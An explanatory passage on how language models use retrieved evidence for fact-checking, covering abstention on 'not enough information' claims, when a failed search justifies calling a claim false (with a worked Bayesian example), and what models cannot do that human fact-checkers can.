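Evidence can supply facts that a model never learned, including those from after its knowledge cutoff. It doesn't determine how to apply a rating scale or how much proof to require. The source may be unreliable, or the model may misread it. Evidence may also be unavailable for some claims. Every claim that DeVerna and colleagues tested had a corresponding PolitiFact article, and they acknowledge that performance may be worse on breaking news.

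A search about an undocumented claim often returns pages on the same subject that don't settle whether the claim is true. Pavlíček and colleagues' results suggest that such pages can lead a model to give a verdict anyway. On FEVER claims labelled "not enough information", their system abstained on 24 of 34 when it searched the small collection, but on only 6 when it searched all of Wikipedia. The team didn't check whether the pages supported the extra verdicts, so some of the labels may be wrong. DeVerna and colleagues' models also used "Not enough information" poorly when the matching summary was missing, though they could sometimes have answered correctly without it.

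A failed search can suggest that a claim is false. One claim Quelle and Bovet tested was that President Trump's limousine driver had performed burnouts for the crowd at the Daytona 500 race. The model found reports that the car had taken a lap but nothing about burnouts, and correctly answered "False". *LLMpedia* (2026) forbids this inference in its fact-checking prompt, because a model without such a rule confuses evidence that doesn't mention something with evidence that contradicts it.

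Whether the inference is sound depends on how likely a report would be if the claim were true. Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the search, and r the chance that the search would find a report of a true claim. If no report ever confirms a false claim, then

P(true | no report found) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p, the probability that a claim is true before looking for evidence, is 50%. For a stunt in front of television cameras, r, the probability of finding evidence if the claim is true, might be 95%, and finding nothing lowers the probability that the claim is true to about 5%. For a free rave in a small town, r might be 20%, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to 44%. A model that answered "false" in both cases would be wrong almost half the time on claims like the one about the rave.

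Searching harder won't help if nobody has written about the event. A human fact-checker can gather new evidence by questioning the people involved or consulting experts, as PolitiFact did when it checked whether a $400 million payment to Iran was a ransom. The models in these studies could only read what others had already published.
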